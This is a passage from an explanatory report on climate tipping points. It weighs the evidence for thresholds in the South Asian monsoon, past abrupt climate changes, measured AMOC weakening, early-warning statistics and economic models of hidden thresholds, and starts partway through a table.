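|---|---|---|
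| None | 3.00 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 24% |
| 90% | 0.02 | 5% |
| 100% or more | No jump | Fades to zero |

Levermann and colleagues are right that moderate cooling leaves a threshold in place. But the jump shrinks quickly as the cooling grows, and at 90 per cent very little of it remains.

The two groups disagree about how much of the heat from rain is used up by the cooling of rising air, known as adiabatic cooling. In Boos and Storelvmo's standard settings, the reference value is 3.6 for the cooling and 3.0 for the moisture supply, so the cooling uses up more heat than the rain releases. Such a monsoon exports energy and can last only where the land and sunlight keep supplying it. In the 2009 model, the monsoon imports energy, so it can sustain itself. Boos and Storelvmo cite observational estimates that monsoon regions export energy in summer. Their *Reply to Levermann et al.* defends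 the linear result as based, in the words of its title, on a "well-verified balance between adiabatic cooling and latent heat release".

Both sides accept that rain is the main source of heat in a monsoon, but a loss of nearly the same size can offset that heat. Levermann and colleagues also argue that their original equation included the cooling implicitly, and in the longer version of their 2016 letter they derive it again from the heat budget of the whole column of air. But in the final equation, the heat leaving the region still depends on the temperature difference between land and sea. In a real monsoon, air enters near the ground and leaves high in the atmosphere, and the heat it removes depends largely on the difference between those two levels. The derivation therefore does not seem to resolve the objection, and Boos and Storelvmo have the better case on the theory.

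### Tests in a comprehensive climate model

Boos and Storelvmo's simplified model leaves out the Earth's rotation and other processes that might cause a jump, so they also ran CESM, the climate model family that van Westen and colleagues used for the AMOC. They changed one influence at a time:

- **Carbon dioxide:** from 0.25 to 16 times its level of 367 ppm, or about 92 to 5,900 ppm, for 100 years at each level.
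- **Asian emissions of sulphate and of soot:** separately, over the same range of multiples, for 30 years each.
- **The reflectivity of lowland India:** from 0, where the ground absorbs all sunlight, to 1, where it reflects all of it, also for 30 years each.

South Asian monsoon rainfall and wind fell almost in a straight line as India became more reflective, with no abrupt jump in any of these runs. The monsoon did not shut down even when India reflected all incoming sunlight. An earlier simple model by Zickfeld and colleagues had predicted a shutdown once the region reflected half of it. The overshoot calculations by Ritchie and colleagues used a similar critical value, 0.53. If the CESM result is right, their safe overshoot times for the Indian monsoon refer to a threshold that the real monsoon does not have.

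Carbon dioxide had the opposite effect. Each doubling added roughly the same amount of rain until the concentration reached four times its modern level, and further doublings each added more. Rain increased even though the winds weakened, because warmer air carries more moisture.

Boos and Storelvmo also looked for hysteresis. After simulating 30 years with perfectly reflective ground in India, they suddenly made the ground perfectly absorbing. By the second year, the monsoon was as strong as in a run that had started with absorbing ground. An ice sheet or the AMOC would take centuries or longer to recover from a collapse, if it recovered at all.

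These runs are stronger evidence than either simple model, but they come from one climate model with known errors in simulating South Asian rainfall. They also covered a much narrower range of sulphate levels than the 64-fold range in emissions suggests. The amount of sulphate in the air varied only 2.5-fold, because much of it comes from natural sources and other regions. Boos and Storelvmo accept that a forcing over a much larger area might still eliminate the monsoon.

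More recent simulations also show a fairly steady response. *Asian summer monsoon orbital variability directly paced by CO2 and precession* (2026) compares 219 simulated climates from the past 800,000 years. Summer rainfall in Asia rose and fell with the temperature difference between land and sea, with a correlation of 0.93. A straight line accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation. This leaves limited room for a large jump in that model, although a correlation cannot exclude one.

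### Two states within a single year

Monsoon rains start suddenly every year. Sunlight increases smoothly through spring, but the Somali jet, a strong low-level wind off East Africa that feeds the Indian monsoon, goes from its winter to its summer speed in about a week. Katzenberger and Levermann (2025) argue in *Monsoon hysteresis reveals atmospheric memory* that this is a switch between two stable states of the atmosphere.

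PIK's *The atmospheric memory that feeds billions of people* (2025) reports that monsoon rainfall depends on earlier weather as well as current sunlight, and puts the switching point between dry and rainy conditions at about 35 kilograms of water vapour above each square metre of ground. In spring the air is dry and has to fill with water vapour before the rains can begin. In autumn the air is still moist, so the rains continue under the same sunlight that was too weak to start them in spring.

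Oceans also store heat from one season to the next, so Katzenberger and Levermann had to rule them out as the source of this memory. They simulated an imaginary planet with a ring of land around it and a simple ocean that exchanges heat but has no currents. Katzenberger, Petri and colleagues (2024) report in *Monsoon Planet* that a shallower ocean, which can store less heat, produced larger hysteresis. They also cut the sunlight to its minimum on 1 August. Rain continued for about 19 days, until the water vapour fell below the switching point, and the store took 57 days to empty. Separate simulations in *Hysteresis and delay behaviour of tropical rain belts* also produced a seasonal memory without any ocean.

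A delay alone can make spring and autumn differ under the same sunlight, just as afternoons are warmer than mornings when the sun is equally high. Katzenberger and Levermann's model provides better evidence for two stable states, because both persisted in it for more than 60 years. That result applies to a very simple planet without mountains or realistic continents.

#### Why a seasonal switch does not imply a permanent shutdown

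Even if the rains switch between two stable states, on and off, the yearly monsoon may still respond gradually to pollution or warming. In a simple hypothetical case, sunlight, measured from its yearly average, follows a smooth wave with a summer peak of 1. Rain starts when sunlight rises above 0.5 and stops when it falls below 0.3, so the rainy season lasts 134 days. If pollution removes 0.1 from the sunlight all year, the season shortens to 121 days. Removing 0.4 shortens it to 72 days, and removing 0.5 shortens it to 37. With any greater loss, the season disappears abruptly because the summer peak no longer reaches the level that starts the rain.

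These numbers are invented, and the size of the final drop depends on the gap between the two switching levels. But a similar shortening happened in CESM. When India reflected 80 per cent of the sunlight, the Somali jet strengthened a month later than usual and weakened earlier in the autumn. It still strengthened within about a week, and its peak speed hardly changed. The summer average declined smoothly even though each year still had an abrupt start.

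To show that the yearly monsoon could shut down, researchers would need evidence that a plausible change could keep the summer peak in radiation below the level at which the monsoon starts. The seasonal switch does not provide this evidence, because the yearly swing in sunlight is far larger than the changes people are likely to cause. The 2009 model does not provide it either, because it describes only the rainy season and, according to Levermann and colleagues, does not capture changes from one year to the next. They interpret its two stable states as wet and dry spells within one season, such as the very dry July of 2002 in India. A shutdown lasting years would need radiation to stay below the threshold.

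The moisture memory also lasts only weeks and is cleared by the dry season, so it cannot carry a failed monsoon into the following year. Levermann himself says in PIK's announcement that the monsoon "crosses its tipping point every year and then returns". He thinks this could help researchers locate the tipping point from observations and develop an early-warning system. That would be an advantage over studying the AMOC and the ice sheets, which nobody has observed crossing a threshold.

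*Abrupt Climate Change in an Oscillating World* (2018) suggests that one mechanism might cause both the monsoon's yearly switches and the abrupt changes found in records of past climates, but presents this as speculation. Any strong enough self-reinforcing feedback would behave the same way, so a threshold could exist even if the moisture-advection feedback proved too weak. Some past abrupt changes may have come from outside the monsoon. *Different precipitation response over land and ocean to orbital and greenhouse gas forcing* traces those in the Bay of Bengal to shifts in sea temperature linked to the North Atlantic. A monsoon without a threshold of its own could therefore still change suddenly if the AMOC did.

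### Carbon dioxide and aerosols

Carbon dioxide accumulates, but it is not the forcing that would push a monsoon towards a dry shutdown, as even the 2009 model implies. In that model, latent heating, l, is proportional to the humidity of the ocean air, which can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming. When l is large, the monsoon can withstand a radiative loss almost equal to l, so each degree of warming moves the threshold about 7 per cent further away if nothing else changes. *A critical humidity threshold for monsoon transitions* (Schewe, Levermann and Cheng, 2012) describes the reverse case, in which less water evaporates from colder seas until the humidity is too low to sustain the rains.

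Levermann says in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Questions to Prof. Anders Levermann (PIK)* (2010) that every monsoon system could shut down abruptly, and he names land-use change and air pollution as possible human causes. The relevant pollutants are aerosols, tiny particles suspended in the air. One of them, sulphate, comes mainly from burning coal and oil, and it reflects sunlight and cools the surface. In Katzenberger and colleagues' model of a simplified planet, more sulphate reduced monsoon rainfall, while more carbon dioxide increased it.

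Soot has a more complicated effect because it absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air. In CESM, 16 times the present Asian soot emissions strengthened the monsoon winds and increased rainfall in some places, but average rainfall over South Asia fell by about 5 per cent. The same increase in sulphate emissions reduced average rainfall there by about 10 per cent. Both declines are substantial losses for farmers, but neither showed a threshold.

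Rain also washes most aerosols out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, so their effect depends on current emissions rather than an accumulated stock. If a monsoon did have an aerosol threshold, crossing it would involve a flow hazard and a threshold hazard, with no accumulation. Cutting emissions would remove the forcing within weeks, and the rains would probably return within a year or two, given the short moisture memory and the quick recovery in CESM. Accumulated carbon dioxide, by contrast, is likely to affect monsoons mainly by making rain heavier, with some increase for each addition to the stock.

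### Where vegetation could make a difference

Plants can prolong the effect of past rain on a monsoon for much longer than water vapour does. In West Africa, more rain would let vegetation spread north into the Sahel. Plants darken the ground and return water to the air, which can bring still more rain. Warming could push the monsoon towards this wetter state, the opposite of the shutdown feared in India. Boos and Storelvmo suggest that large changes in vegetation, such as a greener Sahara, may help to explain past monsoon jumps that their simulations did not reproduce. Such changes take longer than the few decades most of their simulations covered.

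In the Amazon, trees return rainwater to the air, and the heat released when it rains again helps draw moist air inland from the Atlantic. *The South American monsoon approaches a critical transition in response to deforestation* (2023) describes a model in which the forest and atmosphere together can have two stable states. It assumes such states are possible when it looks for warning signs in observations, so any signs it finds are not independent proof of a threshold. The effects of deforestation, unlike those of aerosol pollution, last for decades, until the forest has regrown.

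### Expert opinion in 2025 and 2026

In the scientific part of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, Abrams and colleagues say with low confidence that the West African monsoon can tip, and they rate it as uncertain whether the other monsoons can. They do not adopt the claim that every monsoon could shut down, but they do not rule out a threshold either. In a May 2026 conference talk, also titled *Monsoon hysteresis reveals atmospheric memory*, Levermann and Katzenberger repeated their case for two stable states and discussed what it might imply for Arctic winter sea ice.

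The evidence now favours a gradual yearly response of the South Asian monsoon to carbon dioxide and to plausible levels of aerosols. A direct test would be to repeat the CESM experiments in several other climate models, with aerosols over a larger area and vegetation that can change, and check whether the summer rains ever fail to start.

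## Evidence from past climates and present measurements

Records of past climates and present measurements can provide evidence of thresholds without a model of the future. Some parts of the climate have changed abruptly before, but under conditions unlike today's. Instruments measure today's climate, but direct monitoring of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) began only in 2004.

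### Abrupt warmings in Greenland

During the last ice age, Greenland warmed by 5 to 16°C about 25 times, each time within decades. After each of these warmings, called Dansgaard–Oeschger events, it cooled gradually for centuries or longer and then dropped back quickly to its cold state. Researchers know this from ice cores. Water containing the heavy isotope oxygen-18 condenses more readily than ordinary water, so cold air has lost more of it by the time snow falls on Greenland. The share left in the ice is therefore a proxy, or indirect measure, of temperature.

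*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) reports that models and past records link these events to switches between two states of the AMOC. The evidence for the current's past strength comes from the seabed. Uranium in seawater produces two radioactive metals, thorium and protactinium, in a constant ratio. Sinking particles carry thorium to the bottom within decades, but protactinium stays in the water longer, and a strong current can carry much of it out of the North Atlantic. A high share of protactinium in North Atlantic mud therefore suggests a weak current.

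Researchers once interpreted high values of the ratio from two cold periods, Heinrich Stadial 1 (about 18,000 to 14,700 years ago) and the Younger Dryas (about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago), as signs of a total or near-total collapse of the Atlantic circulation. But the amount and type of sinking particles also affect the ratio. At a workshop in June 2026, 61 specialists in oceans, past climates and dynamical systems broadly agreed that the evidence for a total collapse is weaker than it once seemed, although the circulation almost certainly changed in strength and structure (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*).

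The ice-age record shows that the climate around the North Atlantic can change greatly within a human lifetime, but not how much carbon dioxide would cause such a change. Carbon dioxide then stood at about 200 ppm, and ice sheets over North America and Scandinavia could release far more fresh water than Greenland does now. The best-documented jumps are also warmings, in which the AMOC probably strengthened, while the present concern is a shutdown. *A reliable benchmark of the last 640,000 years millennial climate variability* reserves "tipping point" for jumps with no possibility of return, which would exclude these events because Greenland returned to its cold state every time.

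### The Sahara and the Asian monsoon

Between about 11,000 and 5,000 years ago, lakes and grassland covered much of the Sahara. The Earth was then closer to the sun in the northern summer than it is today, which strengthened the West African monsoon. Summer sunlight weakened slowly over thousands of years, but some records show much faster drying. In a seabed core from off Mauritania, desert dust increased within a few centuries, about 5,500 years ago. But pollen and sediment from a lake in northern Chad show gradual drying over more than two thousand years. One explanation is that the edge of the desert moved south and reached different places at different times. A single site could then dry suddenly while the region as a whole dried gradually.

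A longer sediment core from southern Ethiopia covers two such changes from wet to dry, the recent one and another about 379,000 years ago. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* uses the core's potassium content as a proxy for dryness. The older change took about 1,800 years, during which 5.8 metres of sediment built up. In both cases, extreme wet or dry spells of 20 to 80 years began to recur more than a thousand years before the main change. The study treats this flickering as a clear early warning. But the flickering also makes the moment of tipping hard to identify, even in hindsight, and people living through it could not have known which dry spell would be the last.

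Stalagmites in Chinese caves record the Asian monsoon in their oxygen isotopes, and uranium decay gives precise dates for their layers. The isotope values jump within decades to a few centuries, at about the same times as the Greenland warmings. These values depend on where the moisture came from and how much rain fell along the way, so a jump need not mean an equally large change in local rainfall. The shared timing suggests that the North Atlantic drove the changes in the monsoon, as it seems to have done in the Bay of Bengal. The records are therefore better evidence of a link between the North Atlantic and the monsoon than of a threshold in the monsoon itself.

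"Abrupt" covers a wide range of speeds in records of past climates. A shift over 200 years is too slow to be abrupt in the IPCC's sense, though it looks sudden in a record of 640,000 years. In Africa, the forcing came from changes in the Earth's orbit, while carbon dioxide changed little. Orbital changes redistribute sunlight between seasons and latitudes, whereas carbon dioxide warms the whole planet all year.

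### Ice sheets in earlier warm periods

Among past climates, the best evidence for a low threshold comes from the ice sheets. About 125,000 years ago, during the Last Interglacial, the world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in 1850–1900, and sea level was probably 5 to 10 metres higher than now, according to the IPCC's 2021 report. Estimates of past sea level come mainly from fossil corals and old shorelines, corrected for later movements of the land. Greenland kept much of its ice, so Antarctica must have contributed too. Genetic similarities between octopus populations on different sides of West Antarctica also suggest that they interbred at that time, which would have required open water where there is now ice.

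Part of northwest Greenland that is now covered by ice must have been ice-free during a warm period about 400,000 years ago, because sediment beneath an ice core from the area was last exposed to sunlight then. Carbon dioxide was at about its pre-industrial level of 280 ppm at the time.

These periods show that modest warmth can eventually remove large amounts of ice. But the warmth lasted thousands of years, and nearly 30,000 in the earlier period. Strong summer sunlight also warmed the Arctic far more than the global average, so the same global temperature today would melt less of Greenland. Corals show how high the sea rose more precisely than how fast it rose. Both crossing a threshold and losing ice steadily would raise the sea, so its height alone doesn't show which happened.

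### Direct measurements of the AMOC

Since 2004, a British and American project called RAPID has measured the AMOC at 26°N. Instruments on moored cables record the density of the water on both sides of the Atlantic, which gives the deep flow. A submarine cable measures the Florida Current through the voltage that salt water produces as it moves through the Earth's magnetic field. Satellite measurements of wind give the remaining part, the flow near the surface.

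The AMOC averaged 16.7 Sv between 2005 and 2021, according to *A pause in the weakening of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. The National Oceanography Centre (2025), the British institute that helps run the monitoring project, announced that the circulation weakened by 0.9 ± 0.7 Sv per decade over the first 20 years of measurements. *Signal and Noise in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation at 26°N* (McCarthy, Hug and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.0 Sv per decade for 2004–2023, with a range of 0.4 to 1.6. The National Oceanography Centre's *Latest AMOC data continues to show a weakening trend* (2026) reports that the weakening continues in the newest data.

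A straight line fits these data poorly. The circulation fell by 5.7 Sv in 2009–2010 and then partly recovered, according to *Wind-driven and buoyancy-driven circulation in the subtropical North Atlantic Ocean*. That drop was three times the whole trend over 20 years. The study of the AMOC's average strength found that the weakening had paused since the early 2010s.

Other measurements disagree on whether the Atlantic circulation is weakening. The University of Miami's *A critical Atlantic Ocean current shows two-decade slowdown, study finds* (2026) describes a decline over a wide stretch of the Atlantic, measured only along its western edge. Rahmstorf (2026), an oceanographer at PIK, summarizes two new studies in an online post. One compared 17 reconstructions of the ocean, which combine measurements with models, and found about 15 per cent weakening in three decades. The other used the heat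 the ocean loses to the air and found about 14 per cent. Climate models, on average, produce about the same decline for 1985–2014. But Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks note that the Florida Current has stayed broadly stable for four decades, and the circulation further north, in the subpolar Atlantic, shows no weakening between 2004 and 2024.

*The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* (Caesar and Rahmstorf, 2026) concludes that the evidence as a whole strongly supports a slowdown caused by global warming, though its size and timing remain uncertain. The specialists at the June workshop disagreed most about whether the AMOC has weakened since about 1850, but they agreed that the direct record is too short to separate the effect of warming from natural variation. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks estimate that this would require a record of 30 to 70 years, which would not be available until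 between 2034 and 2074.

A slow weakening now seems more likely than not, but we can infer little from it about a threshold. At 0.9 Sv per decade, the AMOC would take about 120 years to fall from 16.7 to 6 Sv, the level that Drijfhout and colleagues count as a shutdown, with an uncertainty range from about 70 to more than 500 years. McCarthy and colleagues consider their trend consistent with climate models and inconsistent with a collapse in the middle of this century. The trend is fair evidence against a collapse already well under way, but weaker evidence against a later one, because a system approaching a fold declines slowly at first and then faster.

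### Ice loss measured from space

Satellites track ice sheets by measuring surface height, glacier speed and the small drop in gravity as ice disappears. IMBIE, an international project that combines about 50 such estimates, found that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets raised sea level by 21 millimetres between 1992 and 2020. Their combined loss grew from 105 billion tonnes a year in 1992–1996 to 372 billion in 2016–2020, enough to raise the sea by about a millimetre a year.

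Greenland lost an average of 169 billion tonnes of ice a year over the whole period, but annual losses ranged from 86 billion tonnes in 2017 to 444 billion in 2019, mainly because of the weather. West Antarctica lost an average of 82 billion tonnes a year, while East Antarctica stayed close to balance. This regional pattern fits the models, in which West Antarctica has the lowest thresholds on the continent.

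Ice loss from West Antarctica raises the sea by about 0.2 millimetres a year. If the ice that would be lost after crossing the first threshold took 2,000 years to disappear, the average rate would be five times as high. But a self-sustaining retreat can begin slowly, so the low present rate does not show that the threshold is still ahead. *Monitoring the Multiple Stages of Climate Tipping Systems from Space* notes that an ice sheet can take centuries to millennia to tip. Three decades of measurements cannot distinguish the start of such a retreat from a steady response to warming.

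### Critical slowing down

Fluctuations around losses and trends might locate a threshold even if the losses and trends themselves cannot. A system that is losing stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. Researchers cannot disturb the AMOC experimentally and time its recovery, but the weather disturbs it constantly. When recovery is slow, much of one month's deviation from the average remains the next month, so successive measurements become more alike. Researchers measure this similarity with the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is 0 when one value gives no information about the next and approaches 1 when deviations hardly fade. Disturbances also add up before they fade, so the values spread out more and their variance increases.

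For small disturbances of constant strength σ, a recovery rate λ and a time Δt between measurements,

autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

variance = σ² ÷ 2λ

The table applies these formulas to the worked example of how slow build-up causes sudden change. In that example, the upper state disappears at a stock of 0.885. The measurements are half a time unit apart.

| Stock S | Recovery rate λ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance relative to S = 0 |
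|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.26 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 3.8 |
| 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 17 |

When S = 0.5, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.37 by the next measurement and 0.14 by the one after, but when S = 0.88 it shrinks only to 0.91 and then 0.83.

With real data, researchers first subtract the long-term trend, which would make neighbouring values look alike even in a stable system. They then calculate both statistics in a window that slides along the record and check whether they rise more than expected by chance. A short window gives noisy estimates, but a long one mixes the recent past with a time when the system was more stable.

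Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated when warning signs become detectable in a system that approaches its threshold over 133 years, their estimate for the AMOC. With a 50-year window of data, an increase in variance is detectable only after the system has covered more than half the distance to the threshold. Detecting an increase in autocorrelation at that point would take about 75 years of data. Near the threshold, random disturbances will probably tip the system before the forcing does. By their figures, a useful warning is possible only between about 60 and 20 years before the threshold.

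Simulations also suggest that detecting early warning signals of an AMOC collapse requires a long record. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) caused a collapse in a climate model by adding fresh water. They found warning signals up to 250 years before the collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Climate records are often too short or have too many gaps for these methods, according to *Tipping points and cascading transitions*.

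### Forecasts of the date of an AMOC collapse

The direct record of the AMOC is too short, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region of circling currents south of Greenland. A weaker AMOC brings less heat there. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the change in the world's average sea surface temperature. Around 1970, the variance and autocorrelation of what remained rose above their earlier range.

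They then fitted the equation of a fold to the data, assuming that the forcing was constant until 1924 and has since moved towards the critical level at a steady rate. One fitting method gave a tipping point in 2057. The other, which they prefer, gave 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109. They obtained the range by generating 1,000 artificial records from the fitted equation and repeating the estimate on each.

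These are corrected figures. The paper originally gave a range of 2025 to 2095, which newspapers reported widely. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen disclosed two coding errors in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), an archive of their data and code, and the journal published an *Author Correction* in August 2025.

The range is meaningful only if the assumptions behind it are right. In preparing their data, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global temperature change because this best matched other estimates of the AMOC since 1957. When they subtracted it only once, the estimated date moved 58 years later, from 2065 to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288.

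Ben-Yami and colleagues tested such choices more widely in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times* (2024). The predicted date of AMOC tipping depends on the equation assumed for the approach to tipping, on how well the chosen temperatures represent the AMOC, and on how compilers filled gaps in old ship measurements. Different temperature indices and datasets gave dates from 2050 to 8065. The historical data therefore cannot be used to predict a date, early or late, but this does not show that the AMOC is safe.

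The extrapolation can fail even with perfect data. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line as the forcing rises, so extending the line to zero should locate the tipping point. In the worked example, extrapolating from S = 0 and S = 0.5 gives 0.80, and extrapolating from 0.5 and 0.8 gives 0.87, while the true value is 0.885. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) shows that the method always predicts tipping too early for an equation of this kind and too late for a simple model of sea ice. The straight line holds only close to the threshold, and nobody knows whether the AMOC is close.

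Later studies have looked for a loss of stability without trying to date a collapse. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* used the shells of long-lived molluscs and found two episodes of it, the earlier of which did not end in a collapse of the AMOC. In 2026, Ben-Yami and colleagues compared observed sea surface temperatures with simulations of the same historical period. According to Rahmstorf, they found a loss of stability in the observations but not in the models, and he suggests that the models may be too stable. The observed signal could also have a different cause, such as a change in the weather or in the quality of the measurements.

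### How warnings can fail

Researchers can miss the warning signals if they measure the wrong quantity. Lohmann's 2025 study extends Stommel's model to two northern boxes, one for the Labrador and Irminger Seas and one for the Nordic Seas. As the first box approaches its threshold, random disturbances produce ever larger swings between warm, salty water and cold, fresh water. The opposite effects of heat and salt on density nearly cancel, so the flow hardly changes. The variance of temperature and salinity combined rises steeply, but the strength of the circulation gives almost no warning until the last moment. The AMOC's strength also gave no warning before a collapse in several more complex models.

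Random disturbances can also tip a system before its recovery slows measurably. In a 2010 study, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no such slowing before the Greenland warmings and concluded that such disturbances probably triggered them, although later analyses contradicted this.

False alarms can occur when natural oscillations change in strength, which alters the variance without any loss of stability. In North Atlantic observations, variability has increased in some places and decreased in others nearby, so a search through enough locations will also find a warning somewhere. Lohmann's 2026 review adds that in a chaotic system, two nearly identical runs can show the same signals even though only one tips.

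A warning may also come too late. The statistics assume that the forcing changes slowly enough for the system to stay near its stable state, which is doubtful for the deep ocean today. The 2026 review illustrates this with 10,000 runs of a simple equation whose forcing passes the critical level at a steady rate. The variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after the forcing had passed that level, just before the system tipped. In a single record, the only kind available for the real ocean, the increase was much smaller. Such a late signal might still be useful if the forcing could fall quickly, but accumulated carbon dioxide makes that unlikely.

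Even a genuine and timely warning may not indicate what will happen next. In the model from Lohmann's 2025 study, the outcome depends on differences between the two northern boxes. If the first is fresher and warmer than the second, it collapses alone, leaving a weaker AMOC. If it is fresher but slightly cooler, both collapse together. The warning signals are much the same in either case, and measurements from the second box give no useful warning even when its own circulation is about to stop. A weakened AMOC may also lie between two thresholds. Its variance can then fall for a long time as it moves away from the first threshold and towards the second, which looks like a recovery.

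Researchers need a realistic model of the system to find out whether an early-warning signal comes from critical slowing down, and whether a large or a small change will follow. Lohmann calls this a "catch-22", because the signals appealed to researchers by seeming to work without such a model. Researchers also have no earlier collapses caused by greenhouse gases on which to test the method. The specialists at the June workshop agreed that these statistics are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world.

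Lohmann proposes that researchers reverse the usual order of work. They would first use realistic models to identify the quantity that changes most before a collapse, check that it fits the known feedbacks, and only then look for it in observations. For the AMOC, the best candidates may lie in the deep ocean, where measurements are scarcest.

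## Economic models and laboratory games with a hidden threshold

If early-warning signals cannot locate a threshold in time, people have to decide how much to emit without knowing where it lies. Economists have worked out what a single planner should do in that position, and experimenters have had groups play games for real money with a hidden threshold.

### The expected cost of one more tonne

Suppose that a tipping element has its threshold somewhere between 1,000 and 3,000 billion further tonnes of carbon dioxide, with every point in that range equally likely, and that crossing it costs $100 trillion. The expected cost of the first tonne in the range is

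$100 trillion ÷ 2,000 billion tonnes = $50 per tonne

Only the tonne that crosses the threshold does harm, and it does $100 trillion of damage. Nobody knows which tonne that is, and each one between 1,000 billion and 3,000 billion is equally likely, so a planner who cares about expected costs should treat each as if it did $50 of damage. Viewed from the start, expected damage rises in a straight line, from zero at 1,000 billion tonnes to $50 trillion at 2,000 billion and $100 trillion at 3,000 billion. A threshold of unknown location therefore looks like a stock hazard in advance. If the threshold is more likely to lie in some parts of the range than others, the line bends, but it doesn't jump unless people are fairly sure where the threshold is.

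The expected cost of the next tonne rises as emissions continue without crossing the threshold. If emissions reach 2,000 billion tonnes and nothing has tipped, the threshold must lie in the remaining 1,000 billion, and the next tonne has an expected cost of $100. If nothing has tipped by 2,900 billion tonnes, the figure is $1,000. At today's rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, the chance of crossing the threshold would be 2.1 per cent in the first year within the range and, if nothing had tipped by then, 4.2 per cent in a year starting at the halfway point.

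This calculation assumes that everyone would notice the crossing at once. For an ice sheet, that is plainly wrong.

### Hazard rates and unknown thresholds

Economists have modelled catastrophes in two main ways, which *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) calls the hazard-rate approach and the unknown-threshold approach.

In a hazard-rate model, the chance of a catastrophe in any year depends on the current stock. If the chance is 1 per cent a year at some concentration of carbon dioxide, and the concentration stays there for a century, the probability of a catastrophe during that century is 63 per cent. If none occurs, the risk in the following year is still 1 per cent, because the planner learns nothing from a century without one. Emission cuts can delay the catastrophe, but as long as some risk remains, the catastrophe will come eventually.

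A planner in such a world should therefore prepare for a catastrophe as well as try to prevent it. *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, by de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg, models the catastrophe as a sudden loss of productivity that becomes more likely with warming. In this model, the best response is to save more, so that people have something to live on afterwards, and to tax each tonne of carbon in proportion to the risk it adds. The tax limits the stock of carbon in the atmosphere, which reduces both the risk and the need for savings.

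In an unknown-threshold model, the danger comes only from raising the stock above its previous maximum. If the stock stops rising and nothing has happened, the planner knows that the threshold is higher and that the present level is permanently safe. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel showed in the 1990s that this leads to an unusual policy, in which the best level to stop at depends on the starting level.

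In the $100 trillion example, suppose that emitting a tonne is worth $80 after subtracting all the ordinary damage it does. The planner should go on emitting until the expected cost of the next tonne reaches $80, which happens at 1,750 billion tonnes, when 1,250 billion tonnes of the range remain. Suppose instead that the planner takes over when emissions have already reached 2,200 billion tonnes and nothing has tipped. The expected cost of the next tonne is then $125, so the planner should stop emitting at once. But there is no reason to bring the stock back down to 1,750 billion tonnes, because every level up to 2,200 billion has turned out to be safe. In the general version, the planner would reduce the stock only if the ordinary damage alone justified it.

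Holding the stock constant therefore leaves a permanent risk in the first approach but removes the risk altogether in the second. Each approach has some basis in physics. If random disturbances can push a system out of its stable state, the yearly chance of tipping depends on the stock, much as in a hazard-rate model. If the system tips only when its stable state disappears, an unknown threshold describes it better.

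### How much possible tipping raises the carbon price

The best-known estimate for an unknown threshold comes from Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014). They added a tipping point to DICE, William Nordhaus's standard model of the climate and the world economy, and looked for the carbon tax that maximizes welfare over time. When welfare is maximized, this tax equals the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm from emitting one more tonne.

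The working-paper version, Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, gives the details. The threshold is a temperature, equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest level reached so far and 4.27°C. As of 2005, its expected value was 2.5°C. The chance of crossing it during a year is

(this year's warming) ÷ (4.27°C − current temperature)

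A tenth of a degree of warming carries a risk of about 3 per cent at the 2005 temperature and about 8 per cent at 3°C. The risk rises for the same reason as the cost per tonne in the simpler example.

Crossing the threshold permanently changes how the modelled climate works. In one set of runs, it increases the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C. In the other, it weakens the natural removal of carbon dioxide from the air by 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The planner knows what crossing the threshold would do but not when it would happen, and can adjust policy afterwards. Each extra tonne emitted therefore does additional harm by raising the chance of crossing the threshold and by leaving more carbon dioxide in the air for the worse climate that might follow.

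Without a tipping point, the best tax in 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The strongest version of the first change raises it to $13.50, and the strongest version of the second to $14. The effect grows later in the century. Peak warming falls from 3.3°C to between 2.8 and 3.2°C, depending on the kind and strength of tipping.

These reductions are modest for a threshold that the planner expects at 2.5°C. Under the model's probabilities, a path that peaks at 3.3°C has about a 73 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and one that peaks at 2.8°C still has about a 58 per cent chance, so tipping is more likely than not under the recommended policy. This result depends heavily on DICE, in which the optimal policy without a tipping point already allows more than 3°C of warming. The proportional increase in the tax is more informative than the dollar amounts, though it too would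 be larger in a model where tipping did more damage.

*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) combined the eight tipping points that economists had studied by then. Together, these tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25 per cent in the main estimate, with about a 10 per cent chance of more than doubling it. The release of methane from frozen deposits under the sea and the thaw of permafrost had the largest effects. Permafrost has no single global threshold, so part of the 25 per cent may come from feedbacks that strengthen gradually as the climate warms. Dietz and colleagues think most of their figures are probably too low, because the earlier studies left out some tipping points, many of the links between them and some kinds of damage.

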